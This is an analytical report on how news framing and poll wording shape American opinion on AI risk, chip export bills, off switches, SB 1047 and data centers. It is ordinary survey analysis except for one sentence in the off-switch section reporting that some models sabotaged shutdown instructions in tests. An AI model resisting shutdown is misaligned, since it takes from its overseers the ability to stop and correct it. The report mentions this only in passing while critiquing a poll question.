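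Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

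The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group:

| What people rated | Study 1, February | Study 2, May | Study 3, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
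| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers in the lower three rows would be negative. Five of the six are positive, although only the +0.18 in Study 1 is statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. The sixth, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missed significance (corrected p = 0.051). Study 3 repeated the question with 4,800 people and found a slight rise, with a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a general fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely.

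In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them, than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Human extinction would be much worse than deepfakes, so participants may have been reporting how serious each danger felt rather than how much harm it would do.

These results are good evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't show how institutions divide limited resources. A person can raise one rating without lowering another, but a congressional committee has time for only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, says the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues,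 who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hoes was also cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present ...".

The institutional version of the objection also has weaknesses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one form, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype then draws effort away from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk, and more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from working on present harms. At least until late 2024, the press also carried little talk of extinction that could crowd out other concerns. Existential risk appeared in only about 3% of the news articles that Allaham and colleagues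 collected.

### From worry to regulation

The clearest test of whether alarming news raises support for regulation is an experiment by Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen, published in *Science Communication* in 2025. Hou and colleagues cite it as a reason to expect articles about risk to change opinions. In May 2024, Palm and colleagues gave everyone in an American sample a one-sentence definition of AI. The 1,330 people in the control group read nothing more. Another 829 read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education, and 877 read one of similar length on how AI would harm them.

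Readers of the negative article rated AI's likely effects on daily life 0.80 points lower than the control group on a seven-point scale, and their support for developing AI was 0.67 points lower. They rated federal regulation of AI 0.21 points more important and agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI. The positive article raised ratings of AI's likely effects by 0.40 points and support for developing AI by 0.24 points, but didn't reliably change views on regulation.

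Support for regulation thus moved about a quarter as far as beliefs about AI's effects. This may be because many people already wanted regulation, which left little room for an increase, or because people can think AI is harmful without trusting the federal government to fix it. Either way, the effect on support for a specific hardware rule could be even smaller.

Support for developing AI differed far more between readers of the positive and negative articles in Palm's experiment than between readers of the single sentences tested earlier by Bingaman and colleagues. Palm's two groups differed by 0.91 points, or 15% of the length of the scale. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, 59% of people who read the positive sentence supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read the negative one, and the pictures had no significant effect. A larger effect would be expected from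 an article because it gives readers several arguments.

Palm and colleagues removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. If the groups started out equal in size, this rule removed more than a third of the people given an article. Those who remained may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, which could explain some of the differences between them. Comparing the positive and negative article groups with each other mostly avoids this problem because the rule applied to both.

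The negative article covered job losses, surveillance and worse schooling, among other harms. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which of these changed people's minds, so the article's effect on support for regulation can't be attributed to fear of rogue machines. The question was also broad, and someone who said that regulating "the further development" of AI is important might have been thinking of privacy law, a limit on computing power, or nothing in particular.

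Good news about AI can lower support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that telling Americans about AI's environmental benefits had this effect.

### Which messages people call compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction are a poor choice for campaigners who want people to act. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation. They take existential risk seriously themselves, so they had no obvious motive to find that it makes a weak message.

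A survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, tested 18 risk messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

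The article says that jobs and children have "the highest potential to mobilize people", but the researchers didn't observe anyone mobilizing. Respondents chose between sentences and didn't have to sign a petition or call a representative. People often find a message compelling without doing anything about it. For example, people in the researchers' own focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

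The scores are also relative. In the usual scoring, a message that people pick as most compelling in 40 of 100 showings and as least compelling in 15 gets +25. Since every question has one pick of each kind, the scores of all the messages balance out to zero, and some theme has to come last even if every message is persuasive. The test can show that people found the jobs messages more compelling than the existential ones, but not that the existential ones failed to persuade.

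Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. The score for mental health was low largely because of one message, in which a speaker said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero. Likewise, a better-written warning about extinction might have scored higher.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the result: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes dramatic, and engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. Each has support in other fields, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that people thought extinction was less likely than the other dangers. Participants in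 Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones.

The test also took place before the "rogue" AI incidents of summer 2026, which gave campaigners a concrete example. The consultancy Engagious tried messages on focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. In its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most successful sequence began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then covered the Hugging Face breach, and ended with future catastrophes. Extinction may therefore work better at the end of an argument than at the start. But the groups were small and participants were not randomly assigned, so the result may be useful to campaigns but is weak evidence about the public.

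Even a successful campaign about jobs or children might do little for hardware policy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about present harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. The rules they list are safety testing before release, independent audits, liability, transparency and protection for whistleblowers. None of these restricts who may buy a chip or how much computing power a developer may use. The researchers also acknowledge that lawmakers might stop at something narrow, such as age limits for chatbots.

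Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization. If they are right, a message that persuades people in a survey may stop persuading some of them once political parties start fighting over the issue.

### How long the effects last

In these experiments, alarming articles clearly raised concern and slightly raised support for regulation. Readers still ranked present harms above extinction as risks. Willingness to act is the least tested of the four outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition in their studies, but their article focuses on the ratings.

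The experiments on concern and regulation all measured opinions in the same session as the reading, so they can't show whether any change in opinion lasted. The care-robot film that Appel and colleagues showed to students gave them a clearer idea of what such robots do, and this effect lasted two weeks. That result is only a partial guide to how long concern lasts, because worry may fade faster than factual knowledge.

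Follow-up surveys are expensive partly because effects shrink over time. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so if half the effect of an article survives for a month, detecting it takes about four times as many participants as detecting the original effect. Some of the original participants will also not return.

### Why assigned reading has larger effects than ordinary news

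Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50 to read several pages about AI, tested them on each article and excluded those who did badly. Hardly anyone reads a newspaper that carefully. An ordinary reader may see the headline, skim two paragraphs and stop, and many people will never see the article. Those who do may also read a reply to it the next day, which participants in an experiment don't get.

Suppose, for illustration, that a frightening article lowers a careful reader's opinion of AI by 0.5 points. If one adult in ten comes across the article, a third of those read it to the end, and half of the effect remains when a pollster calls, the national average falls by:

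0.5 × 0.1 × 0.33 × 0.5 ≈ 0.008 points.

No ordinary poll could detect that. Experiments with assigned reading show how an article can affect someone who reads it closely. Publishing the article usually has a much smaller effect.

In March 2026, Harvard University held a public discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 attendees who completed surveys before and after the discussion. Afterwards, their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or something close to it was 70%. Of these attendees, 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. People who attend such an event are usually already interested in the subject, so the figures are weak evidence of how the same discussion would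 affect a random audience.

Ordinary news exposure is repeated, which is an advantage over an experiment. Someone who follows the news may read hundreds of articles about AI in a year, and small effects could add up if most of the articles present AI in a similar way. In the 2020 panel survey by Brewer and colleagues, people's use of technology news predicted how their support for AI changed over about six months. This is some evidence that effects add up, but it is only a correlation.

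## Polls on chip exports, limits on computing power and off switches

Frightening articles slightly raise support for regulation in general, but no experiment shows whether they raise support for rules on chips. Pollsters have asked about such rules directly. Few of them also ask whether people worry about AI and publish the two sets of answers together, so most polls don't show whether the people who worry are the ones who want hardware controls. Advocacy groups paid for most of these polls, and the answers vary widely with the wording.

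### Two polls on chip sales

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,023 likely voters about three chip bills then before Congress. Respondents read one sentence about each bill and no arguments for or against it (*Export Control Toplines*, 2026).

| Bill | What the question told respondents it would do | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Strengthen congressional oversight of exports of advanced AI chips and technologies | 66% | 13% | 21% |
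| MATCH Act | Make companies in allied nations follow American rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| Chip Security Act | Make chip exporters add checks and report signs of diversion to banned countries or users | 60% | 15% | 24% |

All three bills have since become part of the proposed defense bill. Lawmakers had worked on them for months, but bipartisan criticism of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped speed them up, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

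The one-sentence descriptions mentioned aims that few people would object to and left out the drawbacks. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the OVERWATCH Act also contains the defense bill's ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. Someone could approve of "congressional oversight" without knowing about the ban. The sentence on the Chip Security Act mentioned only "checks", not tracking, and the institute's press release changed this to "security checks".

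In early May, the conservative think tank American Compass (2026) had YouGov ask 1,000 registered voters a longer question about whether the United States should sell AI chips to China, with a short argument for each side. A second question offered a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the best, again with arguments for and against. When the answers are combined, 58% would prohibit any sale, 33% would sell only the less advanced chips and 9% would sell the most advanced ones.

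The 58% chose a stricter policy than the current one. Officials already consider exports of H200 chips to China case by case, and the defense bill's ban covers only the newer Blackwell chips. The compromise that 33% preferred is therefore closer to current policy and to what Congress is likely to pass.

The question was fairer for including both sides' arguments, but it still leaned toward a ban. Only the case for a ban included a rebuttal of the other side, which was that China would never let an American company control its market. The argument against selling also came last in both questions. Respondents were told as fact that the United States is "far ahead of China" in AI chips, which makes the lead seem worth protecting. They also could not answer "not sure".

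That last difference makes the two polls hard to compare. Among people with an opinion, 80% to 84% supported the bills in the institute's poll. On the more general question of whether to limit chip sales, 64% of the institute's sample chose restricting them "when needed to protect U.S. national security" over helping American companies sell more. Even someone who thinks restrictions are rarely needed could agree with that wording. In the American Compass poll, 91% would withhold at least the best chips from China.

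Both sponsors favor restrictions. American Compass has published a policy framework calling for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent research, but Daniel Colson founded it to advocate policies against catastrophic AI risks. In *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024), the institute said that it sought to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". The sponsors' aims are a reason to check the poll questions, which both organizations published in full, but they don't make the numbers false.

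### Reasons for withholding chips

American Compass asked the 909 people who would ban some or all chip sales which argument they found most compelling. The combined column below weights the two groups by size.

| Argument | Would sell only less advanced chips | Would prohibit any sale | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime | 26% | 44% | 37% |
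| China lures American companies, takes their technology and pushes them out | 29% | 18% | 22% |
| The United States is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead | 18% | 17% | 17% |
| None of these is a good argument | 27% | 21% | 23% |

Danger was the most popular reason for keeping chips from China, well ahead of winning the AI race. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents were evenly split on whether winning an AI race with China was important at all. So supporters of the restrictions don't necessarily see AI as a race.

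The danger argument is closer to the theme of rogue machines than anything else in the chip polls, but people could choose it for two different reasons. They might fear that any advanced AI could escape control, or they might think AI is safe in American hands and want to keep it from the Chinese Communist Party. A pollster could separate these groups by adding the option "AI is dangerous whoever builds it".

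American Compass also asked how worried people were about various aspects of Chinese progress in AI, including superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Among baby boomers, the share who were concerned about superintelligence exceeded the share who weren't by 77 points, the same as for China's military. Among Generation Z, the difference was 36 points for each. People evidently take the idea of Chinese superintelligence about as seriously as Chinese weapons. The published results don't show whether the people most worried about superintelligence were also the ones who wanted a ban.

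### Fear of AI and distrust of China

Only 39% of Generation Z wanted a complete chip ban, compared with 69% of baby boomers. Less fear of AI or less distrust of China could explain this gap equally well, because Generation Z was both less concerned about Chinese superintelligence and much less likely to call China a rival or an adversary.

Differences between the parties are more informative, because the two explanations predict different ones. In another AI Policy Institute poll, of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. If concern about AI drove support for export controls, Democrats should have been at least as supportive as Republicans, but 61% of Democrats supported them compared with 72% of Republicans, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). With about 350 people in each party,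 gaps of up to about ten points could be due to chance, so neither difference means much by itself. But Republicans were also more supportive of all three chip bills, by 9 to 18 points, and of American Compass's complete ban, by 17.

Republicans in the American Compass survey were also far more hostile to China, which is the more likely reason for the party gap. Within each party, people who fear AI may still support chip controls more than those who don't, but the published tables can't show whether they do.

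RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. RAND, a research organization, surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. People more familiar with AI thought American leadership in it more important, but they were neither more nor less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from views of China rather than from fear of AI. That inference is shaky, because knowing more about AI may reassure some people and alarm others, and the two effects could cancel out. Singer's Oxford thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security* (2024), offers some support from abroad. It concludes from survey experiments, including one on threats to Taiwan's chip industry, that people become more willing to bear economic costs when a technology pits them against an adversary.

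The evidence that worry matters is better for rules on AI in general. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a nationally representative survey of Americans. People who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support slowing its development and banning advanced systems, even after accounting for how often they encountered news and stories about AI. Support for regulation was also higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies.

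This directly tests the link between beliefs and policy views, but it shows only a correlation, and it covers slowdowns and bans rather than chips. A person who wants to stop anyone from building dangerous AI and a person who wants America to build it before China can both support an export ban, but only the first would also support a limit on American companies.

### Messages about an arms race

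If people support chip controls because they distrust China, stressing the U.S.-China rivalry should increase that support. Zhang and Dafoe tested a similar idea in their 2018 survey, as described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The researchers randomly assigned the other respondents to one of three short news articles:

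- a nationalist one, in which a senior National Security Council official urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead of China;
- one on the risks of an arms race, in which Elon Musk warned that it could lead to a catastrophic war;
- one on common humanity, with the same warning about war and a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that risks a worse arms race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that means giving up some advantages.

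The article on arms-race risks reduced agreement with military investment by 27% but did not reliably increase agreement with cooperation. Neither the nationalist article nor the article quoting Hawking changed either answer much.

The experiment measured only what a nationalist article adds to a security frame, because the control group had already read about an arms race with China. The article's weak effect therefore doesn't show that security framing doesn't work. To measure the effect of the frame itself, researchers would need a group that read about military AI without any mention of China. The chip polls have the same limitation. Colson said of his institute's June results that voters put security first "when security and commercial innovation are framed as competing priorities", and the institute's questions framed them that way for everyone.

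It is also strange that the two articles warning of catastrophic war had different effects. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or the appeal to common humanity may have diluted the warning. The difference could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements gave six comparisons, and if none of the articles had any effect, the probability that at least one comparison would look significant at the 5% level is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶).

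Many people saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. On average, respondents mildly agreed with both statements, and the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05. American Compass found a similar mix eight years later. Most of its respondents wanted to stop all chip sales to China, yet 66% wanted President Trump to seek a deal with Beijing to increase economic cooperation, while 12% wanted a harder line.

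The experiment included no questions about chips, and it isn't clear how the warning about war would affect opinion on them. Readers who see an export ban as a move in the race might turn against it, while those who see it as a way to keep a dangerous technology from spreading might support it more strongly.

### Software and hardware in one question

In its June 10–11 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked about export controls "to limit the sharing of AI software and hardware" with China, Russia and other adversaries, and gave an argument for each side. Of the respondents, 64% supported the controls, 16% opposed them and 19% were unsure.

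Chips and software are very different to control, because officials can stop a shipment of chips but can't recall a model whose weights are public. A respondent who wanted to block chips but thought it futile or harmful to restrict software had to accept both restrictions or reject both.

The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, apparently from May 2024, asked 1,053 people about stopping Chinese companies from renting computing power over the internet from American firms such as Google and Amazon. It asked separately about banning the export of powerful models to potential adversaries. Time reported that in another of the institute's polls, from June 2024, 63% said exporting such models should be illegal.

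| What the rule would keep from China or other adversaries | Date | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Apparently May 2024 | 61% | 10% | 30% |
| Powerful models | Apparently May 2024 | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| "AI software and hardware" | June 2026 | 64% | 16% | 19% |
| Advanced chips and technologies (the OVERWATCH Act) | June 2026 | 66% | 13% | 21% |

Support hardly varies, although the rules would do quite different things and the questions were asked two years apart. People may not distinguish between computing power, models and chips, or they may know the difference and not want China to have any of them. The table doesn't show which is right, but either way the answers seem to depend more on who would receive the technology than on what it is.

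### The 86% who want an off switch

An off switch was the most popular hardware-related idea in these polls, though it may not involve hardware. In the June 10–11 survey, 86% agreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", 6% disagreed and 9% weren't sure. Agreement was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) acknowledges that the question didn't specify how the switch would work. The institute lists three places where a government or company could intervene. At the chip level, controls could use licensing or a feature that lets a chip prove what it is and how it is configured. At the model level, a company could cut off customers' access or restrict what the model can do. At the data center level, someone could shut off the power or network connection.

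People who agree on the principle could easily disagree about these methods. Cutting the power to a data center is a familiar idea, and the operator can already do it. A switch in every advanced chip would give someone remote control over equipment that hospitals and banks also use. The 86% figure doesn't measure how many people would accept such a switch.

The word "guaranteed" makes agreement even easier because it assumes away the main technical difficulty. Respondents were in effect judging a safety device that works perfectly at no cost. According to the institute's own report, researchers consider reliable shutdown an unsolved problem, and some models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests.

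Unlike most of the survey's policy questions, the off-switch question didn't include an objection to the proposal, such as slower innovation. It also came right after two statements about losing control of AI, one of which began "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems". Those statements probably primed people to think about runaway machines. The institute could have measured this effect by asking half the sample about the off switch before showing them the statements.

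The age pattern fits the idea that fear of AI increases support for shutdown powers. Voters under 35 were less likely than voters overall to be more concerned than excited about AI (41% versus 56%), and less likely to want the off switch (74% versus 86%). But young voters may differ in other ways, such as a general distrust of government controls. Comparing worried and unworried people of the same age would be a better test.

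### "Kill switches" and location checks

A guaranteed off switch is popular in a poll, but supporters of chip tracking have spent much of their time denying that they want one. The dispute began with a bill that Representative Bill Foster planned in May 2025. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), it would both track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting up. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* called this "spy movie-sounding tech". Ten days after the first report, a group of lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described as requiring location verification.

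The idea of disabling chips persisted after the original plan ended. Later in 2025, China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of building kill switches and tracking into its chips, as heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports. In a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, and argued that they never should, because hackers would find them. It compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

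The post helped Nvidia by reassuring Chinese customers and warning American lawmakers that mandatory controls would damage trust in American technology. It argued against switches that disable chips remotely, but didn't discuss checks that only locate a chip.

*The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, builds on that distinction. The group says that a location check would need only a software update, would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and couldn't read the owner's data, and that a chip in the wrong country would keep working normally. The owner would control the software. That answers the complaint about backdoors, but the owner might be the smuggler. The check would then be useful only if the exporter treated a chip that stopped responding as a warning sign.

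The CAIS Action Fund overstates the bill's effect when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware. The passage it quotes provides only that nothing in the bill obliges companies to add mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch, so a company could still add one voluntarily. The passage does refute the claim that the bill would force Nvidia to install a kill switch.

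Critics also have an objection unrelated to the label. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification could itself make chips less secure. That depends on how engineers build it, and the public can hardly be expected to have a view on that.

None of the polls tested the rival labels. The Chip Security Act drew 60% support when the question said "add checks", and nobody knows how much it would have drawn with "tracking" or "a kill switch". The effect of "kill switch" is hard to predict because the phrase has two uses. In messages it tried on focus groups in August 2026, Engagious (2026) listed a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis as a desirable safeguard, alongside stronger chip export controls. That switch would protect the public from AI, whereas Nvidia's post describes one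 that threatens people who have bought a chip. The same people might give opposite answers to a question about a "kill switch for AI" and one about a "kill switch in AI chips".

### Polls on limiting computing power

Pollsters have mostly avoided compute thresholds, which are harder to explain in a sentence than an off switch. None of the questions described here was about whether legal duties should begin when training a model takes a certain number of operations.

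The poll question closest to a limit on computing power was about data centers. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 64% of Americans supported a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans, which would be a very strict limit. However, 63% supported banning smarter-than-human AI itself, so respondents were probably reacting to the phrase "smarter than humans" rather than to the mention of data centers. The result doesn't show that they would support a limit described only as an amount of computing power, with no mention of what the resulting AI might do.

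In the same survey, answers depended on whether the question asked about support or opposition. When asked whether they supported regulation that slows AI development, 71% of people said yes. When asked whether they opposed the same regulation, 37% said yes, so at most 63% can have been in favor. The change in wording shifted support by at least eight points.

Vanderbilt (2023) mentioned computing power explicitly but did not ask about limiting it. Its poll of 1,006 adults in September 2023 explained that AI depends on large amounts of processing power and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had "captured the market". It then asked whether big technology companies should be regulated as public utilities, which would have to give small businesses equal access at transparent prices. Overall, 76% of respondents agreed, including 73% of Republicans. This is a kind of hardware policy, but it would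 spread computing power more widely. People who want cheaper AI could have agreed with it, but so could people who want less AI and did not realize that regulating the companies this way would widen access.

### Opposite results on SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, was the best chance to measure public opinion on a compute threshold. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, and the state could have sued them in certain cases of serious harm. Groups on both sides commissioned polls, and the results differed sharply.

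| When (2024) | Who commissioned or ran the poll | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill | 77% | Not reported |
| July | AI Policy Institute | 59% | 20% |
| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AI Policy Institute | 70% | Not reported |
| September 13–14 | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, a skeptic of the bill | 62% | 25% |
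| September | Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor (national sample) | 80% | Not reported |

The May, Chamber and late August figures appear in an American Prospect article, and the last row comes from Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Support led opposition by 39 points in the institute's July poll but trailed it by 18 points in the Chamber's poll a few weeks later. Public opinion doesn't normally move 57 points in a month, and later polls put support back above 60%.

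Most of the difference comes from the wording. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) told respondents that companies developing advanced AI would have to conduct safety tests and would be liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they hadn't taken precautions. It then presented arguments from both sides, including the supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

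The Chamber's pollster described the bill very differently. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), respondents read that a new state agency would determine how companies could develop AI models, and that small startups could be fined tens of millions of dollars for failing to carry out orders from "state bureaucrats". They also read that the bill might drive companies and jobs out of California, but read nothing from its supporters. Just before this, they had read in another question that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

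The claim about startups was the most misleading part of the question, which didn't mention that the bill's thresholds excluded nearly all startups. A company that spends $100 million on training one model isn't small, and The American Prospect noted that this was more than the estimated cost of any known model at the time. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

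The institute's question didn't mention the thresholds either. It included the opponents' worry about small developers but left out the details that would have helped respondents judge it. So these polls contain very little information about limits on computing power, even though the bill's scope depended on such a limit.

After critics complained about the institute's polling, Colson and Ball, who is also a critic of compute thresholds, wrote a questionnaire together. Their version mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, along with the opponents' argument that the bill would concentrate power in a few companies and harm open-source AI (models whose weights anyone can download). Support was still 62%, which suggests that the Chamber's result depended heavily on a one-sided question. But Ball could have chosen a more damaging objection, such as job losses,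 which are a more immediate worry for most people than concentration of power.

Support in the joint poll fell as respondents considered more of the opposing case. When the pollsters asked which side's arguments people agreed with more, 54% chose the supporters and 28% the opponents. When they named prominent people and groups on each side, the split narrowed to 48% and 33%. These were different questions, so persuasion may not explain all of the decline. But many of the bill's initial supporters were evidently not firmly committed to it.

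The rival pollsters also got different results on who should regulate AI, so each side could quote the one that suited it. Rosenblatt asked whether the federal government or the state was the better place for AI policy, and respondents chose the federal government by 51% to 25%. Colson and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did not act, and 47% said it should, while 34% wanted only federal rules. These answers are compatible, since a person could prefer a federal law but want a state law in the meantime.

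Rosenblatt's memo also reports that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation. None of the five questions it reproduces was about that concern. The pollster told respondents about the concern and then asked whether they supported the bill.

### What the "not sure" answers reveal

Between 21% and 24% of likely voters were unsure about the three chip bills, compared with 9% for the off switch. The share who were unsure was highest, at 30%, for Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. People find it easier to agree with a general principle about safety than to judge a rule on equipment they have never seen.

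Even if everyone who was unsure about the chip bills opposed them, each bill would keep a majority, at 60%, 63% and 66%. But these majorities are less secure than they look, because the people who gave an answer may not have known much more than those who didn't. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, only 35% of adults said they were at least somewhat familiar with semiconductor chips. A year later, roughly three-quarters of the AI Policy Institute's sample took a side on each chip bill. The institute polled likely voters, who tend to be better informed than adults in general, but many of them must have formed their opinion from the poll question itself.

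Voters can reasonably form an opinion on a policy from a one-sentence description. They don't need to understand memory bandwidth to decide that exporters should report smuggling. But an opinion formed this way can change when the description changes, as the SB 1047 polls show, and a campaign that popularized the phrase "kill switch" might change it a lot.

Polls without a "not sure" option don't show how many people have no view. The American Compass and Vanderbilt polls recorded a view for everyone counted in the results, including people who would have said they had none. Some of American Compass's 58% may have picked an answer more or less at random or gone along with whichever argument they read last.

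Pollsters could find out how much of the support is real by adding an invented chip bill to the list, as Alvarez and colleagues did with an invented company. If 50% of voters supported a "Semiconductor Integrity Act" that doesn't exist, the 60% who support the Chip Security Act would be much weaker evidence of real support. Pollsters could also ask the same people again a month later. Someone who supports chip tracking in June and opposes it in July, with no news in between, probably never had an opinion on it.

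## Data centers: how opinion moved and whether fear of AI moved it

Many people who answer poll questions about AI chips have probably never thought about chips before. People have more reason to form an opinion about data centers before a pollster asks, because they can see the buildings, hear the cooling equipment and argue at a public meeting about whether a company may build one nearby.

Opinion on data centers also turned sharply negative in 2026, when many Americans were already worried about AI. Several polls suggest that views of AI played some part in the change, but there is little evidence that fear of rogue machines did.

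### How fast opposition grew

Americans were divided over local data centers in November 2025, when YouGov surveyed 1,000 people for the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. About 40% supported having a data center in their area and 32% opposed it, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). In March 2026 Gallup asked about building data centers locally to support AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor.

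The answer options explain some of that difference, because Gallup's question had no neutral answer. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a similar question in almost the same weeks but offered a neutral answer, and 49% were opposed, 21% were supportive and 30% were neutral. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, close to the 72% in Gallup's poll. In Ansolabehere's poll, 44% of those who took a side were opposed. Opinion probably did turn against data centers over the winter, although people in Ansolabehere's poll also judged a petrochemical plant, which may have made a data center look harmless.

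Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence of change. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked again between June 16 and July 19, opposition to local data centers had risen to 61% and support had fallen to 14% (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026).

Pew Research Center also asked about data centers twice, first in January and then in a survey that ended on August 9. The first and last columns below come from *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (Kennedy, 2026). The middle column is calculated from Pew's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026), which reports that in January 25% of adults had heard a lot about data centers, 50% a little and 25% nothing at all.

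| Data centers are mostly bad for | All adults, January | Those who had heard of them, January | All adults, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 52% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 51% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 40% | 49% |
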